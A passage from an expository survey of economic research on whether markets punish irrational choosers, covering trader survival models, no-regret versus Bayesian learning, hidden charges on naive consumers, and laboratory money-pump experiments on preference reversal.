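Guerdjikova and Sciubba (2015), in *Survival with Ambiguity*, drop the sure-thing principle, which is independence applied to uncertain events. Their ambiguity-averse traders dislike bets whose probabilities they don't know. For example, such a trader would pay less to bet on either red or black from an urn of unknown composition than from one that is half red and half black. If total output is certain, or if the traders eventually learn the probabilities, ambiguity-averse traders survive without affecting long-run prices. They insure themselves fully and behave like expected-utility maximisers with correct beliefs. Otherwise they behave as if their beliefs were wrong and their discount factor differed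 from its true value. If the changed discount factor makes them act patiently enough, they can drive expected-utility maximisers out, just as the patient trader B outlasted A in the rain market.

Loss-averse investors do worse. They judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, and a loss hurts them more than an equal gain pleases them, whereas standard theory assumes that investors care only about what they consume. In *Loss Aversion, Survival and Asset Prices*, Easley and Yang (2015) modelled competition between loss-averse investors and investors with recursive preferences. If loss aversion is the only difference between the two groups, the loss-averse investors are eventually driven out at realistic parameter values. Their wealth may shrink slowly, but they soon stop affecting share prices because they withdraw from the stock market. They can survive if they also differ enough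 from their rivals in patience or in willingness to shift consumption over time.

These models give some support to the idea that markets select against incoherence, but only through its effects on saving and investment. Loss-averse traders lose out because they avoid a profitable asset, without anyone having to pump money from them. The models also cover only mild departures from the theory. None of their traders has cyclic preferences, so the models provide little evidence about whether markets would remove the chooser who pays $1 for each swap.

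### Survival and regret

A trader can also depart from the theory in how it learns. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares Bayesians with no-regret learners, which are algorithms from computer science that need no prior beliefs. The traders buy Arrow securities in a market like the one in the previous section, where the chance of each event stays fixed and everyone reinvests all their wealth.

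An investor's regret compares its results with those of the best fixed portfolio, chosen with hindsight:

regret after T rounds = max over α of Σₜ log α(sₜ) − Σₜ log αₜ(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the event that happens in round t, αₜ(sₜ) is the fraction of its wealth that the investor placed on that event, and α is a portfolio that never changes. Suppose it rains on 60 of 100 days. The best fixed portfolio puts 60% on rain. An investor who put 50% on rain every day has a regret of about 2.0, so the best fixed portfolio would have left it with about 7.5 times the wealth it ended up with. A no-regret learner is an investor whose regret per round tends to zero.

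Prices affect every investor's wealth in the same way, so they cancel when two investors are compared. The logarithm of the ratio of their wealth is the difference between their regrets, plus a constant set by their starting wealth. Easley and colleagues conclude that an investor survives if and only if its regret stays within a constant of every rival's. This is much stricter than the no-regret standard, which requires only that regret per round tend to zero. If one investor's regret after T rounds grows like log T and another's like 2 log T, both meet the no-regret standard, but the second investor's share of wealth tends to zero.

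Even an investor who knows the true probabilities has some regret, because nobody can foresee that it will rain on exactly 60 days. With two possible events, this investor's expected regret levels off at about one half. A Bayesian choosing from a finite list of models does almost as well if the true model is on the list. If it gives three models equal initial weight, its wealth is always the same as if it had split its money equally between three managers, each betting on one model forever. One manager has the right model, so the Bayesian always has at least a third of what it would have had if it had known the truth from the start.

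The best no-regret algorithms guarantee only that regret grows no faster than log T. A learner whose regret does grow at that rate loses to the Bayesian in the long run, although its share shrinks slowly.

The Bayesian loses its advantage if the true model isn't on its list. It then settles on the closest model it has and loses a fixed amount per round on average, so its regret grows in proportion to T. Any no-regret learner eventually drives it out, even if that model is only slightly wrong. If ε is the difference between that model and the truth, Easley and colleagues estimate that the Bayesian can expect to keep half the market for a time of order 1/ε² against a rival with constant regret, and 1/ε⁴ against one whose regret grows like √T. When ε is 0.01, these are 10,000 and 100 million, although the actual times also depend on constants that the estimates leave out.

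In one simulation, the true probability was 0.7 and the Bayesian's closest model was 0.8. Its rival used a standard trial-and-error algorithm and had 0.7 among its options. The Bayesian held half the wealth about half the time during the first 10,000 rounds. But in the second half of a million-round run, the rival held almost all the wealth almost all the time.

This Bayesian was perfectly coherent, but it lost to an algorithm that need not have any beliefs. The market selected for accuracy, so coherence did not protect the Bayesian.

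Easley and colleagues also studied a Bayesian whose list includes the truth but whose updates are slightly wrong. At each step, it gives new evidence a weight of 1 + η and its existing beliefs 1 − η, or the reverse, with equal probability. The errors average to zero, but one error in each direction multiplies the weight of old evidence by (1 − η)(1 + η), or 1 − η², which is less than 1. The learner therefore gradually forgets old evidence, its beliefs keep shifting with recent events, and its regret grows in proportion to T. Any learner that converges on the truth drives it out of the market.

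This is the closest any of these models comes to a penalty for incoherence itself, because the learner has the right model and fails only because it violates Bayes' rule. But the result doesn't establish how quickly it fails. Old evidence typically loses half its weight every 138 rounds if η is 0.1, but only every 14,000 or so if η is 0.01, and by then an ordinary learner would have ample evidence to tell most models apart.

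Other violations of Bayes' rule do no lasting harm, and in a changing market they can let a learner outperform an exact Bayesian. Easley and colleagues designed a learner that updates normally in each round t, then adds a small weight of 1/t² to every model on its list and rescales, which violates Bayes' rule every time. If the true probabilities never change, its regret still stays bounded with high probability, so it can survive even against someone who knows them. If they change to those of another model on the list, it recovers quickly because it has never quite ruled that model out. An exact Bayesian may have become so sure of the old model that a single change leaves it with regret proportional to T.

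All of this assumes that traders reinvest what they earn, so that small differences compound. Easley and colleagues point out that in auctions and online retail, payoffs usually add up across rounds rather than compound, so a slower learner may keep making money indefinitely. An AI agent that spends a fixed monthly budget on its deployer's behalf is in a similar position, because its mistakes don't shrink the next month's budget.

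### When two trading styles need each other

Zhang (2026), in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, an October 2026 paper, leaves out beliefs and wealth and models two styles of trading that spread when they do well. Disciplined traders make up a share x of the market and heuristic traders, who follow emotion, trends or rules of thumb, make up the rest. Their payoffs are:

- disciplined: a + b(1 − x) − κ_R
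- heuristic: c + dx − κ_N

Here, a and c are baseline payoffs, and κ_R and κ_N are costs. If b is positive, disciplined traders profit from the mispricing that heuristic traders create. If d is positive, heuristic traders benefit from disciplined ones, who make trading easier and keep prices closer to true values.

When almost nobody practises disciplined trading, its advantage is θ = a + b − c − (κ_R − κ_N). Zhang shows that if 0 < θ < b + d, both styles persist, and the disciplined share settles at θ/(b + d) from any mixed starting point. In his example, a, b and c are 1, d is 0.6, κ_R is 0.4 and κ_N is 0, so the disciplined share settles at 37.5%.

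Zhang treats AI trading mainly as a fall in κ_R, the cost of disciplined trading. In his example, cutting that cost to zero would raise the disciplined share to 62.5%. Heuristic traders would disappear only if disciplined trading cost at least 0.6 less than heuristic trading. If each style harms the other, so that b + d is negative, a mixed market can become unstable and move towards whichever style starts above a threshold. Zhang suggests this could happen if many traders relied on similar data and models.

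Zhang's model makes it easy to see the conditions under which heuristic and disciplined traders can coexist, but it is weak evidence that those conditions hold. Heuristic traders persist in the model largely because Zhang assumes that disciplined traders help them. He hasn't yet added a mechanism for setting prices or compared the model with data on who trades.

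## Models of firms selling to consumers who make mistakes

A shopper can keep making the same mistake for life, because her wages replace the money she loses. Whether it costs her anything depends partly on the market. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, imagines someone who wrongly believes that eating an apple will save her life and would therefore pay $10,000,000 for one. In a competitive market, she pays the same price as everyone else. If she believes only one farm's apples will save her, and the farmer knows it, she will pay far more.

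### A charge that some consumers overlook

*Behavioral Industrial Organization* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2018) sets out a simple model that generalises the one in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006). Some consumers in the model are naive, meaning they mispredict a price, a product or their own future behaviour and don't know it. When they buy, they ignore one charge, called the additional price, which they pay afterwards. For example, someone might choose a bank account without thinking about overdraft fees. Sophisticated consumers foresee the additional price and, in the simplest version of the model, avoid it at no cost.

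Two firms stand at opposite ends of a street, with consumers spread evenly between them. Each consumer buys at most one unit. The model uses these symbols:

- v is what the product is worth to a consumer.
- c is what it costs a firm to supply one unit.
- t is the cost to a consumer of travelling the whole street. If t is high, few people will switch firms to save a little money, so competition is weak.
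- α is the share of consumers who are naive.
- a is the additional price. Firms set it as high as they can, because it doesn't affect which firm anyone chooses.

The visible price is then:

f = min{c + t − αa, v}

To see why, suppose each firm has half the customers and one firm cuts its visible price by a small amount x. It gives up x on each existing customer, or x/2 in total, and wins over x/(2t) of all consumers. If it earns m per customer, the cut raises its profit whenever m is greater than t, so firms keep cutting until m equals t. A customer brings in f + αa on average and costs c, so f + αa − c = t. The visible price f can't exceed v because nobody will pay a visible price above what the product is worth to them.

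Suppose v = 100, c = 40, t = 10 and a = 20. If all consumers are naive, the visible price is 30 and they pay another 20 afterwards. Their total of 50 is what rational consumers would pay. Firms know that each customer will bring in 20 later, so they compete for customers by taking 20 off the visible price. Competition can therefore return to naive consumers what firms earn from their mistakes, a result economists call safety in markets.

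If only half the consumers are naive, the visible price is 40. The naive pay 60 and the sophisticated pay 40. Firms still earn 10 per customer on average, so they gain nothing from the mistake. The money the naive lose goes to the sophisticated, who get the discount without paying the charge.

The table shows the total price for different values of t.

| t | Everyone rational | Everyone naive | Half naive: the naive pay | Half naive: the sophisticated pay |
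|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 30 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| 60 | 100 | 100 | 110 | 90 |
| 70 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 100 |
| 80 | 100 | 120 | 120 | 100 |

When t reaches 80, each firm is effectively a monopolist over its half of the street. Naive consumers pay 120 for something worth 100 to them, and the firms keep the extra 20. These consumers make the same mistake in every row, but it costs them between 0 and 20, depending on how hard the firms compete and how many other customers are naive.

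A consumer who overlooks a charge has a wrong belief about the price. That belief can still be coherent, so the consumer need not violate any axiom. But incoherent choosers can also pay charges they didn't foresee.

### Borrowers who reverse their plans

DellaVigna and Malmendier (2004) pioneered models of firms that sell to people with self-control problems. Heidhues and Kőszegi use a loan to show how such a problem creates an additional price. When repayment falls due, the borrower gives too little weight to later costs, and when she takes out the loan, she underestimates how strongly she will do this.

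Suppose a borrower expects to count each dollar of later repayment as 81 cents when her loan is due, but will actually count it as 80 cents. The lender charges no interest if she repays on time and 25% if she repays late. When she takes out the loan, she expects to repay on time, because paying $1.25 later would feel like paying $1.01, which is more than the $1 due. When the day comes, paying $1.25 later feels like paying exactly $1, so she is just willing to wait. On a $1,000 loan, her one-cent error per dollar costs her $250 in unexpected interest, because the lender chose the rate at which that error changes her decision.

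If all borrowers are like her, perfect competition forces lenders to return the $250, perhaps as a discount or a gift for taking out the loan. She still loses, because the hidden interest gives lenders a reason to lend too much. Each extra dollar lent brings in 25 cents that she doesn't expect to pay, so lenders offer terms that lead her to borrow until the last dollar is worth only 75 cents to her. Competition can't return the value lost this way, because nobody receives it.

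If only half the borrowers are naive, the gift on a $1,000 loan falls to $125, and sophisticated borrowers keep it and pay no interest. Gabaix and Laibson credit DellaVigna and Malmendier with this kind of result, in which people who don't recognise their self-control problems subsidise people who do.

A well-meaning lender that had to break even could not help the naive borrower. It might offer a smaller loan with no late charge and no gift, but she would turn it down because, by her own forecast, other lenders' terms are better. Heidhues and Kőszegi point out that perfect competition maximises the value consumers think they are getting, subject to firms covering their costs. Competition therefore protects her only to the extent that her forecasts are right.

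### Why competition rules out Dutch books

Laibson's lecture illustrates Laibson and Yariv's theorem that competitive markets contain no Dutch books with a consumer who has 3 units to consume on day 1, 2 on day 2 and 1 on day 3. She has logarithmic utility, and each day she gives the utility of each later day half the weight of the current day's. On day 1 she therefore cares equally about days 2 and 3. She wrongly expects to feel the same on day 2, when she will care more about day 2 than day 3.

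| | Monopolist trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| Initial consumption on days 1, 2 and 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the trade on day 1 | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the trade on day 2 | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

On day 1, she gives the monopolist a little of her total in return for equal amounts on days 2 and 3. On day 2, she gives up a little more to move some consumption from day 3 back to day 2. She ends up with less on every day than she started with, and the monopolist has about 0.33 of her original 6 units. If she had foreseen the second trade, she would have kept her original 3, 2 and 1.

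Competing traders offer better terms, in this example a unit on one day for a unit on any other. She still reverses her plan, but she ends where she started. More generally, every trade at market prices exchanges things of equal market value, so her trades can't form a Dutch book. A Dutch book would leave her with less on at least one day and more on none, which would be worth less at any positive prices.

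The theorem assumes that consumers' preferences are time-separable, so that the utility of consumption in one period doesn't depend on consumption in another. It also assumes competitive equilibrium, in which no trader can dictate prices and all markets clear.

Trading can harm a consumer even where the theorem holds. In another of Laibson's examples, the same consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 for days 1, 2 and 3, and competitive trading leaves her with 3, 2 and 1. This isn't a Dutch book, because she consumes more on day 1. Yet she would have been better off without the market, judged by her preferences on any of the three days. Even a sophisticated consumer, who foresees her later choices, ends up with the same 3, 2 and 1 unless she can bind herself to a plan.

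The same example shows why transaction costs can make Dutch books possible again, as Laibson and Yariv found in 2004. Suppose each trade in the competitive column costs 0.05 units. On day 1 the naive consumer still wants to even out days 2 and 3, and on day 2 she still wants to undo that trade. She ends with about 2.98, 1.95 and 0.98, which is less on every day than she started with. A sophisticated consumer would pay nothing, because she would see that the first trade was pointless.

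### Buyers who misjudge what they are buying

In *Money Pumps in the Market*, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008) study people who use a faulty rule to decide whether to buy a lottery ticket. These people look at one previous buyer and buy a ticket if that person's experience was good. Suppose a ticket costs 10 and has an even chance of paying 12 or nothing, so it is worth 6 on average. Half of those who follow the rule will see a winner and buy a ticket, losing 4 each on average.

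Rubinstein and Spiegler show that speculative trade in an asset with no intrinsic value can exploit people who use the same rule. The asset never pays anything, so its owner can profit only by selling it to someone else, who must then find another buyer or take the loss. A newcomer who asks a recent seller how it went may well hear a success story.

This is consistent with Laibson and Yariv's theorem, which covers consumers who are wrong about their own future behaviour, because Rubinstein and Spiegler's buyers are wrong about the asset. Competitive prices can protect someone who knows what she is buying and later changes her mind, but the price of a worthless asset may depend on other people's mistakes.

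Competition between sellers doesn't fully protect people who rely on anecdotes. Heidhues and Kőszegi describe Spiegler's model of "quacks", who sell treatments that do nothing. Each patient hears one story about a patient of each quack and one about someone who went untreated, and assumes the same things would happen to him. If there are two quacks and half of all people recover anyway, one patient in eight hears that the first quack's patient recovered and the other two people didn't. He concludes that the first quack is sure to cure him and that he won't recover otherwise. Each quack has a monopoly over the patients who heard that only his treatment worked, so both make profits.

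### When firms keep the money

Safety in markets requires that firms can cut the visible price far enough. Some countries ban supermarkets from selling below the wholesale price. If a similar law applied in the street example, with t at 10 and all consumers naive, the visible price could not fall below 40. Consumers would pay 60 instead of 50, and firms would earn 20 per customer instead of 10.

Heidhues and Kőszegi collect several other reasons for a price floor. In the United States, the Investment Company Act of 1940 stops mutual funds from favouring new investors, so a fund cannot use a signing bonus to return the management fees that investors overlook. If a printer maker prices its printers too low, people will buy a new printer instead of a cartridge. A firm that pays people to become customers may attract those who take the money and never incur the hidden charge. Firms will also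 avoid very low prices if such prices make consumers suspect a catch, and will therefore keep more of the hidden revenue.

Competition also weakens when consumers cannot compare offers well. For example, if people underestimate every part of the price by the same percentage, price differences influence them less than they should. In the street example, someone who notices only 80% of every price behaves as if t were 12.5 instead of 10. If everyone does this, the price is 52.5 instead of 50. Firms cannot compete the extra 2.5 away, because no part of the price gets consumers' full attention.

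Adding sellers may do little to help consumers who make mistakes. Laibson reports that when consumers choose whichever product looks best but misjudge each one by a random amount, the markup over cost is proportional to the typical size of their errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution, going from 10 sellers to 1,000 cuts the markup by only about half, and with a million sellers it is still about a third of what it was with 10. If they follow an exponential distribution, adding sellers doesn't reduce the markup.

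### Purchases worth less than they cost

When firms do return the money through a lower visible price, that price can still lead naive consumers to buy products worth less to them than the total price. Suppose t is 0 and everyone is naive, so the visible price is 20 and the total is 40. Someone who values the product at 35 will buy it, pay 40 and lose 5. The firm has spent 40 to make something worth 35 to him. It makes no profit on the sale, so the buyer is harmed by his mistake but not exploited.

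Sophisticated consumers add to the waste. If half the consumers are naive, the visible price is 30. A sophisticated consumer who values the product at 35 buys it and gains 5, even though it costs 40 to make. Naive consumers cover the shortfall.

Eliaz and Spiegler (2015), in *Beyond "Ellison's Matrix"*, describe a model in which consumers can also be harmed even when profits are low. Two firms each choose a product and a marketing message. Each consumer starts with one firm's product and considers the other only if its message catches his attention. Under certain conditions, firms earn the same profits as they would if everyone considered both products. Heidhues and Kőszegi note that some consumers still end up with an inferior product, and that consumers bear the entire efficiency loss.

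### Sellers who can tell who is naive

In the street example, naive consumers pay more when they share a market with sophisticated ones. If both firms could tell the two groups apart, they would compete for each separately, and with t at 10 everyone would pay 50. Without that ability, the naive pay 60 and the sophisticated pay 40.

Heidhues and Kőszegi, however, describe an argument by Johnen that naive consumers pay more when only one of two competing firms can identify them, perhaps from its records of existing customers, than when both can. Suppose t is 0 and half the consumers are naive. The uninformed firm would lose money at any visible price below 30, because it would attract both groups. The informed firm can therefore offer naive consumers a price just below 30, collect another 20 later and earn nearly 10 on each of them. Naive consumers then pay about 50 in total, compared with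 40 if both firms could identify them and competed for their business.

Recognition can also hurt everyone when the hidden charge is costly to collect. A casino, for example, may spend money on free drinks to make people gamble more than they planned. *Using Information about Naivete to Price Discriminate* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2014) models this by adding a cost k(a) to each sale, which rises with the additional price a. Firms choose a to maximise αa − k(a), where α is the share of their customers who are naive, so they impose higher hidden charges when that share is larger.

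Suppose k(a) = a²/40, c is 40, competition is perfect and half the consumers are naive. If firms cannot tell the groups apart, they set a at 10, which adds 2.50 to the cost of each sale. Sophisticated consumers pay only the visible price of 37.50, and naive ones pay 47.50. If all firms can tell the groups apart, they set a at 20 for naive consumers, which adds 10 to the cost of each sale, and at 0 for sophisticated ones. Naive consumers then pay 50 and sophisticated ones pay 40. Both groups pay 2.50 more than before, and firms still only break even.

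When firms can tell which consumers are naive, naive consumers are worse off because firms spend more on exploiting them, and sophisticated consumers are worse off because they lose their subsidy. Heidhues and Kőszegi prove that this information lowers total welfare whenever the cost function k meets a condition that most cost functions in economics satisfy. The result depends on the cost falling on sales to both groups. They find in their 2018 survey that if the only waste is the effort sophisticated consumers make to avoid the charge, perfect information removes it, because firms stop imposing the charge on people who would avoid it.

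Information about customers' ordinary preferences tends to have a better effect than information about their mistakes. Heidhues and Kőszegi compare two kinds of bank customer who overdraw often. If a bank learns that a customer overdraws knowingly, it can lower her overdraft fee and charge her more for the account, which she will accept because she values the cheaper overdrafts. If it learns that she overdraws by mistake, it raises her overdraft fee instead, because she won't pay extra for a cheaper service that she doesn't expect to use.

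### Why rivals don't warn consumers

Gabaix and Laibson use a hotel example to explain why a firm can fail to win customers by exposing its rivals' hidden charges. In the example, a room costs 100 to supply. Naive guests at one hotel spend 20 on extras such as parking and phone calls, which cost the hotel nothing, so competition brings the advertised price of the room down to 80. A rival called Transparent charges 100 with free extras and warns everyone about the first hotel.

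The guests who hear the warning still choose the first hotel, but they avoid the extras by taking a taxi and bringing a mobile phone. This costs them 10 in inconvenience, so the first hotel now costs them 90 in all, which is still less than Transparent. The warning has made them less profitable for the first hotel and brought Transparent no business. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing.

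The curse depends on how many guests are naive. If their share is α, the advertised price is 100 − 20α, and a sophisticated guest pays 110 − 20α including the inconvenience. This is below Transparent's 100 only if more than half of guests are naive. In general, hidden prices can persist if the share of naive consumers exceeds the cost of avoiding the charge divided by the charge. Below that share, firms reveal the price of the extras and cut it to 10. The room then costs 90, so everyone pays 100.

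Learning makes hidden prices harder to sustain. If customers face the charge twelve times and the naive ones learn to avoid it after three, the required share of naive consumers is four times as high. In the hotel example it would be 200%, so no share would be enough. But Gabaix and Laibson point out that new naive consumers keep arriving, so hidden prices may last even if each person learns.

Firms have even less reason to reveal hidden charges when a product is worth less than it costs to make. Suppose a product costs 40 to make and is worth only 35, but naive consumers buy it because they see a price of 20. A firm that revealed the full price could charge at most 35, which is less than its costs. Advisers and brokers may not warn consumers either. In a model by Murooka, which Heidhues and Kőszegi summarise, intermediaries who earn commissions fail to warn consumers exactly when the hidden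 charge is large, because the deceptive firm can then afford to pay them more.

When the product is worth more than it costs, competition may encourage firms either to be honest or to confuse consumers. In the street example with t at 10, all consumers are naive and a law keeps the visible price at 40 or above, so they pay a total of 60. If one firm's warning would make everyone notice the hidden charge, each firm would gain by issuing it and undercutting its rival, because the 20 it earns per customer is more than t. The total price then falls to 50.

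Now suppose that one firm's small print is enough to confuse everyone about both firms' prices. If both were charging 50 with no hidden charge, either could switch to a visible price of 40 and a hidden charge of 20. That firm would keep at least half the customers and earn 20 on each instead of 10, so the total price returns to 60. Heidhues and Kőszegi know of no research on which of these assumptions better describes real markets.

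## Laboratory attempts to take money from inconsistent choosers

Experimenters have run money pumps on people for real money. They used preference reversal, an inconsistency in which someone chooses one gamble over another but puts a higher price on the one he turned down. They didn't look for subjects with cyclic preferences among three goods, like the chooser who pays $1 a swap.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

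Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed people pairs of bets, each made up of a safer bet and a long shot with a bigger prize. In one pair that several experiments used, the safer bet has 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The long shot has 25 chances in 36 of losing $1.50 and otherwise wins $16. The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.86 and $3.85.

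Subjects choose between the two bets and also price each one separately. To encourage honest prices, experimenters often ask a subject for the lowest price at which he would sell the bet, then make a random offer. If the offer is at least as high as his price, he sells the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise he plays it. Overstating his price can only hurt him, because he may miss an offer he would have preferred to the bet.

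When Lichtenstein and Slovic used real payoffs, subjects chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher in 32% of cases, and did the opposite in only 5%, according to the review *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003). Careless answers should produce both kinds of reversal, so the imbalance suggests a systematic cause, but Braga leaves open how much of the pattern random error could explain.

In 1979, the economists Grether and Plott ran experiments designed to discredit the finding of preference reversals, but they reproduced it, even among subjects who played for real money. Alós–Ferrer, Granić and colleagues reproduced it again in *Preference Reversals* (2015) and found that people take longer to make the choices involved in reversals.

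Lichtenstein and Slovic explain preference reversals by suggesting that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting down too little, which inflates the price of the long shot most. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, tested whether cyclic preferences could be the cause instead. They took 620 reversals in which a fixed sum of money lay between the subject's two prices, and looked at how the subject chose between each bet and that sum. Someone with cyclic preferences would take the long shot over the money, the money over the safer bet, and the safer bet over the long shot. Only 10% of the cases fitted this pattern. In about two thirds, the subject took the money over either bet, despite having priced the long shot above it.

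Most of these people therefore ranked the bets differently when choosing than when setting a price, rather than having cyclic preferences. To exploit them, a trader has to get a price from them at one step and a choice at another. A trader who offered them only choices would find few cycles to exploit.

### Running the pump

Suppose a subject chooses the safer bet over the long shot but prices the safer bet at $3 and the long shot at $5. The experimenter sells him the long shot for $5, swaps it for the safer bet, and buys the safer bet back for $3. The subject again owns neither bet and has $2 less.

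Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien ran this pump in 1985. As Braga describes the experiment, each subject started with $7, chose between the bets in six pairs and priced all twelve bets. The experimenters told him only that they could make any trades that agreed with his answers. Afterwards, they put him through one cycle of trades for every pair in which he had reversed, and he did all the tasks again. Other subjects did the same tasks twice without being pumped.

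The table gives Braga's figures for both groups. The last column multiplies the two before it to estimate what each subject lost to the pump, or could have lost in the other group. The estimate is rough because it assumes the average price gap applies equally to every reversal in a run.

| Group and run | Reversals per subject | Average price gap | Estimated loss per subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumped, first run | 2.42 | $3.27 | $7.91 |
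| Pumped, second run | 1.60 | $1.77 | $2.83 |
| Not pumped, first run | 1.89 | $4.79 | $9.05 (not taken) |
| Not pumped, second run | 1.68 | $3.41 | $5.73 (not taken) |

Braga concludes that people become less inconsistent after a money pump has exploited them. The estimated loss fell by 64% in the pumped group, but it also fell by 37% in the group that was not pumped, so practice probably accounts for part of the improvement. The evidence that pumping made reversals rarer is even weaker, because the pumped group started with more reversals than the other group and ended with about as many.

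Chu and Chu (1990) give clearer evidence of learning. They showed 83 subjects one pair of bets at a time and asked them to choose one and state a "fair" price for each. Subjects knew they would have to make any trade consistent with their answers. If a subject's choice contradicted his prices, Chu and Chu took him through the cycle of trades, asked about the same pair again, and repeated this until his answers were consistent.

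On the first pair, 29 subjects reversed, and they stopped after an average of 1.7 cycles. Sixteen subjects reversed on the second pair and seven on the third. Of the 40 subjects who had been through the money pump before the third pair, only one reversed on that pair, compared with six of the 43 who had not. The 43 had been the more consistent group until then, so this is strong evidence that people learned to avoid the pump by going through it.

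Chu and Chu's result is weaker evidence that the money pump made subjects' preferences coherent. Braga points out that the subjects had no chance of playing the bets, so it made no difference to them which bet they preferred. They could protect themselves from the pump by making their answers agree, whatever they thought of the bets.

### Why the pump is easier to run in a laboratory

Both experiments created by design the conditions that an exploiter would have to find in a real market. Subjects revealed all the relevant choices and prices before any trade. They had agreed to trade on those answers, so they couldn't back out halfway or look for a better offer. In the basic version of Berg and colleagues' experiment, subjects had to buy a bet at the lowest price they had said they would accept for it, which may have been more than they were willing to pay. Berg and colleagues also tried a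 pricing method without this problem and got basically the same results.

Without a money pump, the same inconsistency may cost very little. Harrison calculated in 1994 that subjects in one earlier experiment lost an average of 0.64 cents per decision through inconsistent answers. Each decision had only a 1 in 18 chance of counting, so an answer that did count cost about 12 cents. Braga objects that this is only the smallest loss consistent with the subjects' answers. The expected loss would be four times as large if someone's price for the safer bet were halfway between what the long shot was really worth to him and the price he gave for it. That would be about 48 cents for an answer that counted, still much less than the average of $3.27 that Berg and colleagues took for each reversal in their first run.

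Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, argue that in ordinary life people usually meet such transparent money pumps only in confidence tricks. They suggest that people protect themselves more with simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, than with consistent preferences. Braga similarly argues that arbitrage has long disciplined currency traders, who care about market prices, but that consumers buy things for their own use, and it isn't clear that anyone exposes their inconsistencies this way.

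The experiments show how people respond to a money pump, but they can't show whether anyone outside the laboratory would run one. Chu and Chu's results suggest that it wouldn't be very profitable. Their subjects learned to avoid the pump after fewer than two cycles on average, so a trader who had paid to find such people would have little time to recover the cost. He would do better to impose losses that customers notice late or never trace to their own choices, like the hidden charges in the previous section.

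### Whether the lesson carries over

A money pump would matter more if its victims also became consistent in choices that nobody exploits. In *Rationality spillovers*, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) found that market-like discipline in one setting made people more consistent in another, even in hypothetical choices about environmental prizes, such as seeing a grizzly bear. People stopped reversing their preferences by lowering the values they stated, mainly for the long shots. That fits Tversky and colleagues' finding that the price people gave for the long shot was usually the answer inconsistent with their others.

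People may not need to lose money to reverse their preferences less often. Loomes and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment in which Cherry and Shogren only explained money pumps to subjects, using hypothetical examples, and found similar effects. This weakens the claim that exploitation makes choosers coherent. Subjects also put lower values on other low-probability gambles that weren't part of a pair, so they may have learned to distrust long shots rather than to be consistent. That distrust alone would have led them to reverse less often.

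### Learning from markets without a pump

Experience in ordinary markets might correct people's choices even if nobody runs a money pump. In 1996, Cox and Grether had groups of five people sell the same bet in five auctions in a row. The person who asked for the least sold the bet at the second-lowest asking price, and the others played it. Subjects' first prices contradicted their choices in 29 of 60 cases, and 27 of these reversals were of the usual kind. Their fifth prices produced 18 reversals, split almost equally between the two kinds.

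Subjects may have learned how much they valued the bets, perhaps by playing them. According to *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals*, playing bets changes people's answers even when they aren't paid for the results. Stable preferences plus random errors could explain the answers people gave after seeing the bets played, but not their answers about purely hypothetical bets.

*Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2003) considers another explanation for the decline in reversals, called shaping. People who are unsure what something is worth to them may move their bids towards the last market price, even if that price contains no relevant information. In Cox and Grether's auctions, the price was the second-lowest of five asking prices, so anyone following it would usually ask for less the next time. The long shot's price had further to fall because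 people disagree more about its value. Reversals could therefore become rarer without anyone's preferences becoming more consistent. The 2003 experiment found direct evidence of shaping in repeated auctions for lotteries.

In their 2007 experiment, Loomes and colleagues used auctions in which the price was the median bid or asking price, so that people who followed the price wouldn't be pushed in one direction. Each of the 175 students took part in auctions to buy and to sell two bets, one offering a 19% chance of £18 and the other an 81% chance of £4. Each auction ran for six rounds, and at the end the students chose between the bets.

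The experiment tested two departures from standard theory. One was the gap between what people will pay for something and the larger amount they demand to give it up. Among the traders who set the market price for the long shot, this gap averaged £1.65 in the first round. By the sixth it was £0.20, too small to distinguish from zero.

Preference reversal barely changed between the first and sixth rounds. With selling prices, 49 students reversed in the usual direction and 10 in the other in the first round. In the sixth, the numbers were 42 and 19, so the total rose slightly. With buying prices, the numbers were 39 and 10 in the first round and 41 and 12 in the sixth.

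Loomes and colleagues suggest that an auction can correct someone who asks too much because he thinks he is bargaining, since he will miss sales he would have liked to make. But if he bases his price on the size of the prize, the auction won't show him that his price is inconsistent with his choice.

Experience can also create new inconsistencies. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, found little sign that people followed earlier prices, but strong evidence that they cut their bids after bad results. A moderate amount of market exposure removed the usual reversal, but with further exposure the opposite reversal appeared, in which people choose the long shot but price the safer bet higher. A test of consistency after only moderate exposure would have missed this. A likely reason for the new reversal is that long shots usually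 lose, so people who react to losses keep lowering their price for the long shot until it is too low.

### Experienced traders

People who trade for years may learn more than laboratory subjects, who get an hour or so of practice. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, List (2003) studied the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more once you own it, in two real marketplaces, one of them for sports cards. Behaviour came closer to standard theory as trading experience increased. List's experimental test showed that experience itself played a significant role, so the pattern did not arise only because people without the bias trade more.

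Exploitation can't easily explain this result, because the endowment effect alone gives traders little opportunity to pump money from someone. Suppose a collector will pay at most $5 for a card but, once he owns it, won't sell it for less than $8. A trader who sells it to him and buys it back loses at least $3. The effect instead harms the collector by making him refuse good trades, and he can learn to accept them without anyone having taken his money.

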